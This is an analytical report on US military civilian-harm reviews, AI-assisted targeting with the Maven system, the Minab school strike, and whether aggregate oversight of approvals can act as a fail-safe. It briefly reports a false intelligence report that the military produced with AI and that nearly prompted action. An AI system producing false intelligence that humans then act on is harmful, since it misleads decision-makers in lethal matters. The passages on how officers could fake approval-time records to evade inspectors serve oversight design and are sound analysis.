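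The Pentagon's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025 describes how the military reviews reports of civilian harm. A small team called a civilian harm assessment cell first compares the reported time and place with records of American operations. If it finds no match, it may recommend going no further. Otherwise, people who did not take part in the strike examine video, intelligence, press reports and, if possible, witness accounts to assess whether it is "more likely than not" that American forces harmed civilians. A commander then approves their assessment or sends it back.

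Three airstrikes in Yemen in April 2025 account for all 153 deaths. The units involved did not interview witnesses or visit the sites because the area was contested. The Pentagon decided not to pay the families. On 1 February 2026 it was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen.

Costs of War, a research project at Brown University, counts 208 people killed and 341 injured in the 2025 Yemen campaign, which is 55 more deaths than the Pentagon has counted. Researchers from Mwatana for Human Rights, a Yemeni organisation, visited several of the sites. The gap between the two death counts could narrow, because some of the additional deaths may belong to incidents that the Pentagon has not finished assessing.

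The Department of War's report also gives conflicting figures for one of the three strikes, the attack near Saada on 28 April. The table lists 68 civilians killed and 47 injured, but the text below it lists 47 killed and 68 injured. The total of 153 deaths is based on the table's figure and would be 132 using the figure in the text. The error may be a simple slip, but nobody corrected it before the report went to Congress.

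Congress also can't calculate an error rate from the report, because the Pentagon does not give the number of strikes. The report lists all three attacks in Yemen as "Air", without distinguishing drones from crewed aircraft. It meets a legal duty to disclose civilian deaths but is of almost no use for judging drone use as a whole.

The boat strikes are missing from the total because Southern Command, which carried them out, reported no civilian casualties for 2025. A complete record of these strikes would add to the total only if the Pentagon treated the dead as civilians.

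The report was also late. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained in his office's *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report* that the Pentagon had delayed the report for months, and he demanded that Hegseth appear before Congress.

### From the Kabul strike to a Pentagon plan

The drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten people, seven of them children, led to a better-known American review. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at first called the strike "righteous". The military admitted its mistake after New York Times reporters reconstructed the last day of the aid worker whose car the drone had followed.

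Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, then reviewed the strike and presented his findings that November. He found mistakes but no violation of the law of war. He attributed much of the problem to confirmation bias, saying that analysts expected an attack and read the driver's ordinary errands as preparations for one. He also found that communication had broken down. A child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch, although Said thought an observer could easily have missed the child. He recommended measures against confirmation bias and better checks for civilians before a strike. The Pentagon decided the following month not to punish anyone.

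In January 2022 the defense secretary ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm, and its drafters drew on nine earlier studies. One came from the Air Force inspector general, presumably the Kabul review, which many people had considered worthless because no one was punished. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* attributes the plan to press coverage of botched strikes in Afghanistan and Syria and to pressure from civil society.

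The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, which the Pentagon was to complete by September 2025. Several dealt with problems that Said had identified. For example, the plan called for "red teams", people whose job is to challenge the assumptions behind a proposed strike, partly to prevent mistaken identification. The Army reopened a school for them, which held its first course in the autumn of 2023. The Joint Special Operations Command developed training on cognitive bias and required it before deployment. The Pentagon's Joint Staff updated eight doctrine manuals, including the one on targeting.

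The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) examined how much of the plan the department had carried out. By February 2025, seven objectives were mostly complete and the other four were partly complete. None was fully complete by the end of September. The Joint Staff objected that one had been finished in December 2024, but the inspectors replied that the Joint Staff had supplied no new evidence.

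Some of the failures predated the Trump administration. The steering committee leading the effort did not decide which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024, more than two years after the plan came out. It relied on offices to report their own progress, and an official in the department's policy office admitted that the data were incomplete and inaccurate. Slow hiring also caused delays.

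The department then began to cut back the effort. In February 2025 the acting head of the policy office and the secretary of the Army separately proposed to eliminate or greatly reduce the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which helps commands prevent and assess civilian harm. As of April 2026 Hegseth had not announced a decision, but much of the department had acted as though he had. The steering committee stopped meeting, and the Army stopped funding the instructors who trained red teams and a civilian-harm database due to start operating on 1 October 2025. One command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025.

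### The Pentagon's civilian-harm offices in 2026

The offices still exist, but they are very small. According to Just Security, the centre has gone from nearly 40 staff to seven. Some commands lost their whole civilian-harm teams. At Central Command, which ran the war in Iran, the team went from about ten people to one. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that the plan needed $72.8 million. Congress provided $11.6 million for the 2026 financial year although the Pentagon had asked for cuts, and its request for 2027 appears to contain no dedicated money. These figures come from the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for the programme, but they are consistent with the inspectors' account of large losses.

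In May 2026, a senator asked Admiral Bradley Cooper, the head of Central Command, about public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran. He said his command had not looked into them. Five days later he told a House committee that he and his team had checked the reports over the weekend, and that only the strike on a school in Minab matched an American attack. A weekend is very little time to compare nearly 40 reports with the records of thousands of strikes.

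The Department of Defense Inspector General warned that the department "may not" be complying with the civilian-harm policy that federal law requires. Just Security presents this as a finding that the department is breaking the law, which is somewhat stronger than what the inspectors said.

Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, rejected the inspectors' call for a plan to ensure compliance. He argued that the department met one law because it had named a senior official responsible for civilian harm, and met another because the centre still had full-time staff. The inspectors answered that the first law also requires the official to oversee compliance with the policy, and that the second gives the centre specific tasks. They have a good case, since three of the centre's nine statutory purposes were supposed to depend on the database that the Army stopped funding. But the inspectors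 could not compel Colby to act, and all their recommendations remained unresolved when they published.

The Intercept (2026) reports that a former head of harm assessments at the centre called the inspectors' findings a "whitewash" that played down the damage. The administration had dismissed the previous inspector general, and critics doubted his successor's independence. The report was still awkward for the Pentagon. On the day it came out, Adam Smith told the Army secretary at a budget hearing that he was "in violation of the law right now on civilian harm". In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other lawmakers echoed the inspectors' concerns in a letter to Hegseth (The Intercept, 2026).

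The United States has withdrawn from some of the international work on protecting civilians in war. Allam and Rose (2026), in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*, reported that the US sent no delegation when a group it had helped to found met at NATO headquarters in September.

### Correction or cover

Supporters argue that retrospective reviews correct policy and leave a record that others can use. Critics answer that a government can cite its reviews as proof of good conduct and carry on as before.

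The Pentagon's annual reports give critics some of their best evidence. The report for 2024 stated that all operations that year were "consistent with the best practices" in Obama's order. The following year's report repeats the sentence with the date changed, although the number of acknowledged deaths had risen from two to 153. It also describes at length how assessment cells are supposed to work but doesn't mention that the Pentagon had lost many of the people who did the work, so a reader who knew only the report would think the system was intact. Human Rights Watch rejected the Pentagon's account and called for the attacks on Ras Isa port and a migrant detention centre near Saada to be investigated as possible war crimes.

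It is harder to show whether the reforms that followed the reviews saved lives. Current and former officials told ProPublica that the 2022 policies would almost certainly have reduced the harm of the past year, which is plausible but untested. The jump from two deaths to 153 is not conclusive evidence, because the deadly strikes in Yemen took place in April 2025, when the cuts were only a few months old, and the campaign itself had changed. By the Costs of War count, American strikes in Yemen killed five civilians in the 13 months before Trump took office and 208 in less than two months the following spring. Decisions to attack targets such as a working fuel port may have mattered more than the loss of staff who assessed the results.

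Some corrections are small and easy to trace. In February 2024 a child died and two others were injured at a weapons range in Syria. According to The Dallas Express, the military's assessment recommended a fence or barrier to keep people out. A fence is cheap, doesn't restrict commanders, and might well prevent another death. The British and American governments resisted much more strongly when reviewers asked them to limit whom they could kill or to open their files on a decision.

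Reforms lasted longest where Congress had written them into law. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the statute that requires the Center of Excellence, but the statute was still in force a year later, so the center survived with its seven staff. The law did not require the red-team school or the database, so officials could stop both by cutting off their funding.

Official casualty counts also continue to improve after public attention has faded. The Pentagon's report for 2025 adds nine deaths to its figures for 2018. Eight resulted from a ground operation with air support in Al Baghdadi, Iraq, where investigators could draw on witness interviews and site visits, unlike in Yemen. The ninth was a teenage boy killed by an airstrike near El Burr, Somalia. Africa Command had already admitted that the strike killed a woman and a child. It reopened the case when civil society groups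 sent it new information, and its staff reviewed the video again with new methods. The Pentagon added the boy to its count about seven years after his death, and the report does not mention any payment to his family.

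## What it means to delegate lethal authority to a machine

After the 2021 Kabul drone strike, investigators could ask the analysts why they had mistaken an aid worker for a fighter. If software had selected the man as a target and an officer had approved the strike a few seconds later, the investigators would first have had to establish whose mistake it was.

A state delegates lethal authority to a machine when the machine, rather than a person, in effect decides whom or what to attack. Formal procedure does not always show whether a person made that decision. An officer may approve every strike without really deciding anything, and a weapon may fire without further approval at a target that a commander has, in effect, already chosen.

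### Who settles the target

Much of the automation in a drone has nothing to do with choosing targets. A drone may, for example, take off, hold its altitude and fly home by itself. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone can be on another continent but still chooses the targets. Decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for people to approve, come closer to delegation. Whether they amount to delegation depends on what those people can do with the proposals.

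An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines it similarly, but people still disagree about what the term covers, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), illustrates the difficulty with a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a given area. The entry classes the gun as fully autonomous because it both selects and engages targets once it is on, although one could argue that a person remains in control because a commander can switch it off. The entry treats the difference between fully and semi-autonomous weapons as generally one of degree. The US Navy's Phalanx, a shipboard gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, belong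 to the same class as the sentry gun. People can supervise both systems but react far more slowly than the machines do.

These labels describe a weapon, not the decision being delegated. A practical test is to imagine that a proposed target is wrong, such as a school bus mistaken for an army truck, and ask whether anyone would have a real chance to notice and stop the attack. That person needs time, information and the freedom to refuse. If any of these is missing, their approval is only nominal.

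Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, describe a similar standard for "meaningful human control". The approver must be able to follow the system's behaviour as it happens, intervene if it errs, and bear responsibility for the outcome. They also cite research suggesting that people who monitor an automated system can lose track of the situation and find it harder to intervene. An officer may therefore begin to approve by habit, even when there is plenty of time to decide.

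When a drone crew's approval of a strike is only nominal, the real decision may still have been made by another person rather than a machine. For example, a crew that can't check the intelligence behind a target may be passing on the judgement of an analyst in another country. An investigator has to trace the decision back to the point where a different judgement would have changed the outcome, and then establish whether a person or a program made that judgement.

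An autonomous weapon need not involve improper delegation. A captain who switches on a Phalanx gun in the open sea has decided that it may shoot down anything that approaches the ship like a missile, which leaves little of the decision to the gun. An officer who approves strikes on a hundred houses in an hour, without being able to look into any of them, makes much less of the decision than the captain does.

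### Four cases

A remotely piloted drone such as the Reaper is the simplest case. Software steadies the camera and guides the missile, but people choose the target and the crew can hold fire. Human control would be in doubt only if the crew fired at whatever a program marked on the screen.

A drone that homes in on its target after losing its link is a harder case. Suppose an operator marks a tank and orders an attack, but enemy jamming then cuts the link and the drone steers itself into the tank. The operator chose the target, so the machine only carried out the decision. Ukrainian drone companies told Military Times that they always leave the final strike decision to a human operator, and this kind of homing is consistent with that claim if the operator gave the order before the link failed.

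However, a drone that flies to its target alone takes over more of the decision in two ways. The software has to keep recognising the same tank, and if the tank goes behind a barn and the drone follows the tractor that comes out, it attacks something nobody chose. The operator also can't call off the attack. In the American files from Iraq and Syria, civilians often came to harm by entering the target area after the crew had fired. A car travelling at 60 km/h covers about 330 metres in 20 seconds and five kilometres in five minutes, so a drone that flies alone for minutes is acting on outdated information. A force could keep most of the decision with the operator by limiting how long the drone flies alone and making it abort if it loses sight of the target.

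In a third case, a commander sends a group of drones to attack any vehicle of a given type in an area. The drones are autonomous weapons by definition because they select the individual vehicles. How much they decide depends on the type of vehicle, the place and the length of the mission. Suppose the software recognises 95% of army trucks and mistakes 5% of civilian trucks for army ones. In a stretch of desert with 10 army trucks and 4 civilian ones, the drones would attack an average of 9.5 army trucks and 0.2 civilian ones. Around a town with 10 army trucks and 200 civilian ones, they would attack an average of 9.5 army trucks and 10 civilian ones, so more than half of the trucks attacked would be civilian.

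The software and the order are the same in the desert and around the town. In the desert, the commander has largely separated soldiers from civilians by choosing where to send the drones. Around the town, the software has to tell them apart, and it does so badly. A commander who knows what is in the area, knows how the software fails and keeps the mission short has delegated only narrow authority, and may have done so properly. The type of target also matters, because few civilian vehicles look like an anti-aircraft missile launcher, but many look like a military pickup truck.

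Software that proposes targets for rapid approval is the most difficult case, because a person formally makes every decision. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an early example from the 2019 American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Image-recognition software from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters fired on the vehicle. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim of harm.

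The software found the vehicle, and the commander ordered the attack. Whether he chose the target himself depends on what he could learn about the vehicle beyond the software's detection. He may also have considered any vehicle 300 metres from his troops a threat, however it was spotted.

### A thousand targets in a day

By 2026 the American military used such software on a much larger scale. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, it can suggest targets and help staff rank them and choose munitions, and it cuts hours or days of planning to minutes. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it. The system had more than 100,000 users in September, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel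 use Maven Smart System*.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). With its help, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

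A rate of 1,000 targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If a single officer had approved them all, the approval would have been nominal. Ten approvers working in parallel without breaks would have had about 14 minutes for each target. To spend one person's full hour on each, the force would have needed 42 people on duty around the clock, or 84 in twelve-hour shifts. A military with more than 100,000 Maven users could presumably find that many, although most users are not qualified to approve a strike.

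The arithmetic is therefore evidence of rushed checking only if a few people did all of it on the day of the attack, and it doesn't show how many people checked the targets or when. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, say that Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, keeps a list of targets that the United States has compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers would have looked at the planned targets again 24 to 48 hours before the attack. For a target prepared that far ahead, 86 seconds measures how fast the force fired and is little evidence of how long anyone spent considering the strike.

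The average also hides differences between targets, since a known airfield needs less thought than an office block in a city. It may even be too high, because one target can contain several buildings. But O'Connor describes a joint campaign, and if the count includes Israeli strikes, American approvers had fewer targets to review.

Targets that staff added during the war are more worrying, because nobody had spent years preparing them. The overall pace in the first month was about 430 targets a day, so ten approvers sharing the work would have had 33 minutes for each. The Pentagon has not said how many of the 13,000 targets were new. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators' time to review targets was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow. He may well be right, though this is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement.

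Extra time does an approver little good if the intelligence in front of him is wrong and he has no other source to check it against. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a report that circulated during the war about a Chinese ship carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning a response, but the report was false, and the military had used AI to produce it.

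### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and a pharmacy next to it. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. Official reports initially put the total at 168, but in April an Iranian prosecutor put it at 156.

Munitions experts identified fragments from the site of the strike as parts of a Tomahawk, which is a cruise missile launched from ships and submarines, not a drone. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. A Tomahawk steers itself to a place that people have chosen, so it is an example of automated flight. The strike is relevant to drones because critics blamed the targeting software, which can also propose targets for drones.

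The building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data might be the cause. People briefed on the investigation said officers at Central Command had worked out the coordinates from old data that the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied. President Trump has denied American responsibility and blamed Iran.

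Reporters' sources disagree about why nobody caught the error. Albergotti's sources blame the analysts who built the target list for missing the new walls and the separate entrance. The school had a website and appeared in a local business listing, but these sources say the analysts either overlooked this public information or failed to add it to the database. They also think software would probably have caught the mistake, and that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target.

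Four months later, three sources gave CNN a different account, which The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises. Alerts inside the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned that the intelligence was out of date and needed verifying again. Senior officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", and this contributed directly to the strike. If that is correct, the reviewers did have a reason to doubt the target, or would have had one if their superiors had acted on the alerts.

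O'Connor mentions media reports that also cite over-reliance on AI as a cause. This could fit both accounts, because busy staff may assume that somebody has already checked any target in the system. But none of these accounts shows that Maven chose the school. The evidence so far suggests that people put the site on the list years earlier and other people failed to take it off. The final approval may have been nominal because whoever gave it lacked current information, but they were passing on an old human judgement. It is still unclear what Maven did with the target on the day, for example whether it ranked the base highly or only displayed it.

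The legal question is also open. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that a war crime requires more, such as a wilful attack on civilians, and that intent is notoriously hard to establish.

The Pentagon has had most of a year to answer. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. CNN, in a report carried by Egypt Independent, said that independent investigators gave Central Command their findings in April. An official said the later delay was because the failures went back years and needed further examination. On 19 May, Admiral Cooper told a House committee that the investigation was still under way but nearing its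 end.

In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, Common Dreams reported in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) that the Pentagon would withhold them until after the midterm elections. The elections were on 3 November, and the Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November.

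### Traces in the records

If officers across a force start approving strikes without really reviewing them, the file on a single strike will seldom reveal it. An officer who has studied a target carefully leaves the same signature as one who clicks "approve" out of habit, and when the software is right, both approvals lead to the same strike. The difference shows up over hundreds of decisions, if the force keeps the right records.

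| Record | Pattern that suggests delegation | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Approval times | A few seconds per target, and fewer when many targets are waiting | Staff had studied the targets earlier |
| Refusal rates | Almost no refusals, even when the software does poorly | Staff had already removed the weak proposals |
| Engagements after loss of link | A growing share of attacks, or longer flights without a link | The enemy has begun to jam more |
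| Target categories | Broader descriptions, such as "truck" where the order used to read "armed truck" | The enemy has changed its vehicles |
| Software changes | A jump in proposals or a drop in refusals just after an update | New sensors are finding more real targets |

Refusal rates are probably the most useful of these if the software's error rate is also known. Suppose the software proposes 2,000 targets in a month, the approvers refuse 10, and a later check of a random sample suggests that about 10% of the proposals were mistakes. Even if all 10 refusals were correct, the approvers caught only about 5% of the roughly 200 mistakes. A force could measure this more directly by including targets it knows are wrong in an exercise and counting how many the approvers reject.

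Approval times are easy to collect but also easy to misread. A log records when somebody clicked, which may be half an hour after a team agreed on the target or a minute before anyone had looked at it. An overseer would want to compare how long the officer had the file open with how much material it contained. If the file includes four minutes of video and the officer had it open for 20 seconds, he did not watch all of it.

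The records should also identify the software version, because an update can change who gets attacked without anyone changing an order. A unit might review only proposals that a program rates at 90% confidence or higher. Military Times cites an experimental Air Force targeting program that in 2021 was correct about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. A 90% threshold would not filter out that program's errors.

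Military Times also cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's rate fell below 30%. These figures are old, and the current software may be much better. They also measure only object recognition, which is just one step towards a strike. The language models in Maven change too. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that Maven now includes Grok, and mentions earlier reports that it included Claude. If the two models summarise the same document differently, an investigator needs to know which summary the officer read.

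The CNN account of Minab suggests that it would also be useful to record which warnings staff dismissed, who dismissed them and why. Dismissing one warning may be sensible, but if a command dismissed nine out of ten during the week it had the most targets to approve, its reviewers probably no longer had the time or freedom to refuse.

Outsiders can't yet look for any of these patterns in American strikes. Shabibi reports that the number of strikes Maven's algorithms aided in Iraq and Syria is still classified. He examined Somalia, where the military introduced the software in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. But without knowing which strikes involved Maven, nobody can tell whether the software or a more aggressive campaign made matters worse.

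### Whether a machine should ever decide

The best argument for delegation starts from how badly people make lethal decisions. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel. A machine does not panic or want revenge. It also has no life to protect, so a commander can program it to wait for certainty where a frightened soldier would shoot. Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command argued in 2005 that robots would do better than soldiers, partly because "they don't forget their orders."

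Machines may also provide more reliable evidence of wrongdoing than soldiers do. *Warfare* cites research in which up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines said they would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. An autonomous drone has no loyalty to comrades, and its log could preserve everything it detected, as long as its owners don't delete it.

If software killed fewer civilians than people do, insisting on a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths, and whoever insisted on it would owe the victims' families a reason. Albergotti compares this to self-driving cars, which in his view cause far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, although a single crash can end a company's programme.

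The evidence for restraint is much thinner in war. Nobody has published error rates for human and machine decisions about similar targets. Even a lower error rate may not reduce the harm, because automation lets a force attack more often. If a force halves its rate of harmful strikes from 10% to 5% but goes from 1,000 strikes to 4,000, its harmful strikes double from 100 to 200. A flaw in widely used software can also recur in every unit, while a human analyst's blind spot affects only that analyst's cases. Feldstein makes a similar point about design flaws.

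Minab is a better argument for a narrower use of machines. A program that compared satellite images or searched the internet might have found the school, and according to CNN, software did warn that the data were old. A military could gain much of the promised restraint by letting such a program block a strike until a person has dealt with the warning, without ever letting it approve one.

Larry Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. He also thinks it matters less whether a human or a machine decides than whether anyone checks the results afterwards. An overseer with good casualty data could work on that basis, but people who think delegation is wrong in itself would object even if the machine never hit a civilian.

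Critics of delegating lethal authority to machines mainly argue that killing a person requires judging that this person may be killed, and that only someone who understands what death is can make that judgement. In their view, a program that matches a person to a pattern does not make such a judgement. Jungherr and colleagues find this concern in the work of Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow, who object to handing lethal judgement to machines, not only to the errors machines might make.

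War has arguably never met this standard. An artillery crew shelling a wood kills the men in it without considering each one. But someone did decide that the wood was a military target and that the men in it were soldiers. The objection is therefore weak against drones that attack missile launchers in an empty desert, where a commander has made the same kind of decision, but strong against drones that sort people in a town into fighters and civilians.

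Responsibility is a separate problem. Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind, which a machine lacks, so if nobody intended or foresaw a killing, there may be no one to punish. *Warfare* argues that the operator chose to use the weapon and is a better candidate for blame than a tool. This works well when the operator could have predicted what the weapon would do, but it seems unfair when the weapon did something its tests gave no reason to expect. The state might then blame a junior officer for a decision that its engineers and generals had given to the machine. Someone who only nominally approved a strike could be blamed unfairly in the same way, with his signature as evidence against him.

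Delegation also removes people who might refuse to fire. The Reaper crew who refused a shot in Afghanistan could do so because they had judged the man for themselves. Programmers can write rules for holding fire, but a government that wants an unlawful campaign can have those rules changed, and every drone will follow the new ones.

Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026, a month before the war in Iran. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular of six military uses of AI in every country, including China and the United States. People who rejected lethal autonomy on principle were less willing to support that use, but this objection had little bearing on their support for military AI in general. A government that keeps an officer in place to approve each target may therefore avoid much of the public's objection, even if the officer has no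 time to review the target.

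## Can review of the whole act as a fail-safe?

Nominal approval can spread through a force without breaking the rule that a person must approve every strike, but someone who read a whole year's files might notice it. Review of drone use as a whole could therefore serve as a fail-safe, a safeguard that limits harm when the primary one has failed. How well it could work depends partly on what the primary safeguard is and how it is likely to fail.

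### The primary safeguard

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, usually called Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012. Its stated aim, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, was to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". These failures can come from human error, faulty code, poor communications or enemy hacking. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 but left its core unchanged, according to the announcement in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

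The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A commander may exercise enough judgement by choosing where to use a weapon, against what and for how long, as a ship's captain does when he switches on a Phalanx gun.

Senior officials must also review and approve an autonomous weapon twice, once before formal development begins and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval, and a similar group gives the second. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, are exempt from these reviews, and so are supervised systems that defend a ship or base against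 incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for an urgent military need.

These reviews can stop a bad weapon before anyone uses it, but they judge only its design and intended use. Suppose officials approve a drone for hunting missile launchers in open desert, and two years later a unit under pressure sends it to hunt pickup trucks near a town. A substantial change of purpose calls for a new review, but the unit may not consider the change substantial, or may not report it.

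The directive is also easy to change because it is a department policy, not a law. On 5 June 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update the directive within 90 days, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. While the update was pending, Just Security published an article complaining that people routinely confuse the categories of weapon. The confusion matters because a weapon that officials class as semi-autonomous does not have to go through the senior reviews.

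No treaty provides a comparable safeguard, and none specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons. The expert group conducting the talks works by consensus, so a few unwilling states can block a text. Its mandate was to prepare the elements of an agreement for the convention's review conference in November 2026. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with Russia among the three, to hold additional consultations in New York. Any new treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

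### Four premises

The primary safeguard can fail because officials approve a weapon they should have rejected, or because units use an acceptable one badly. Review of the whole would then limit the harm if four things were true:

1. Delegation leaves traces in the records.
2. The overseer can obtain those records.
3. The overseer recognises the traces before the practice is entrenched.
4. The overseer can bring about a halt.

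The argument holds only if all four premises are true. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%.

### Do the traces exist?

Overseers can use approval times, refusal rates and similar records to detect delegation across hundreds of decisions. But people adapt to being measured. Once officers know that overseers look at approval times, they can open a file, wait two minutes and click to approve. Their logs will then suggest careful review, and overseers will be worse off than before, because records that once helped them spot delegation will falsely reassure them.

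However, some traces are much harder to fake than others. An officer can wait two minutes before approving a strike without thinking about it, but to produce a believable pattern of refusals he has to find the targets that deserve refusal, which is most of the work he was avoiding. An exercise that plants known errors among the proposals is even harder to cheat, as long as officers can't spot the planted proposals without checking them.

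Some drones may leave no record. An overseer can count a missing file as a failure, as an auditor does with a missing receipt, which would give the force a reason to keep the file. This premise is probably the strongest of the four, but only if the force has decided to record what its operators do or a legislature has compelled it to.

### Can the overseer obtain them?

The force holds the records, and several legislatures have accepted laws that keep their committees away from current operations.

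Supporters of aggregate review could put more emphasis on its lower security risk. Log entries showing approval times, refusals and software versions need not identify an informer or a future target, so a ministry could release thousands of them with less risk than one complete strike file. The overseer would still need some complete files to check that the entries were accurate, but could wait until those operations had ended.

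According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, Section 1061 of the defence authorization law for the 2026 financial year already requires the Pentagon to report waivers of Directive 3000.09 to the congressional defence committees, with a description of the weapon, the reasons and the expected duration. The Institute for Law & AI lists the waiver policy among the law's notable provisions.

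The committees can therefore learn when officials knowingly set the primary safeguard aside, but these reports will not cover a weapon that passed the reviews too easily or one that skipped them because officials called it semi-autonomous. The proposed 72-hour notice of autonomous deployments would fill part of that gap. But even good access rules may fail when a government has most to hide. The British government withheld key papers on the Raqqa strike from a committee that was cleared to see them.

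### Can the overseer recognise them in time?

In an invented example, a force carries out 10,000 attacks in a year. In 2% of them, or 200, no person really decided to attack. An inspector draws 150 attacks at random and examines each closely. The chance that a person really decided on any one of these is 0.98, so the chance that this is true of all 150 is 0.98^150, or about 5%. The inspector has about a 95% chance of catching at least one bad case, and would catch three on average.

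If the rate is 0.1%, only 10 of the year's engagements are bad, and the chance of catching at least one falls to 1 − 0.999^150, or about 14%. The inspector would need to examine about 2,600 engagements to get back to 95%.

The inspector can do better by using the traces to decide where to look. Suppose all 10 bad cases are among the 500 fastest approvals. If the inspector draws the 150 from those 500, the chance of catching at least one rises from 14% to about 97%. This only works if fast approval is a good sign of a bad case, and the result would not show how common the problem was in the force as a whole, so a sensible inspector would use both kinds of sample.

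These figures assume that the records are truthful and that inspectors recognise every nominal approval in the sample. If they recognise only half of them, the 95% in the first case falls to 78%. If somebody removes the worst files from the list before the sample is drawn, the calculation no longer holds.

Review also comes after the strikes have happened. If 2% of its attacks lack a real human decision, the invented force carries out about 50 such attacks a quarter. If an inspector samples every quarter and takes another quarter to report, about 100 of them will have happened before anyone outside the force can object.

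By the time a review takes place, reliance on software to approve targets may be hard to reverse. A command that uses it to approve a hundred targets an hour will have trained fewer analysts, promised its superiors a certain pace and signed contracts for the next version of the software.

Large institutions usually take years to settle into a new way of fighting, so an overseer who reviewed a sample every quarter might catch a bad habit while it was confined to one unit. Software is the exception, because an update can change overnight how every unit selects targets. An overseer would also want a fresh sample after each major update.

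### Can the overseer bring about a halt?

An overseer who has found the pattern still has to get someone to end it. Most existing and proposed oversight bodies can only make recommendations, and the Pentagon has left an inspector general's recommendations on its civilian-harm programme unresolved.

A legislature has stronger tools. It can refuse to fund a weapon, forbid a particular use or require certification before the military fields the next version. These tools are slow, but they can halt a practice without anyone having to intervene in the minutes before a strike. Congress could plausibly stop the military from delegating a kind of lethal decision to machines within a year if a majority wanted to, though it is much less certain that a majority would want to during a war.

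In engineering, a fail-safe device usually goes to a safe state by itself when something breaks. On most trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train. When military oversight fails, because the Pentagon sends no records or the committee never reads them, the drones keep flying. Congress could reverse this by making permission to use a class of autonomous weapon expire every year unless an overseer confirmed that it had received the records and checked a sample. Such a law would be closer to a fail-safe than any reporting duty is, but commanders would object that late paperwork could make them lose the use of a weapon in the middle of a war.

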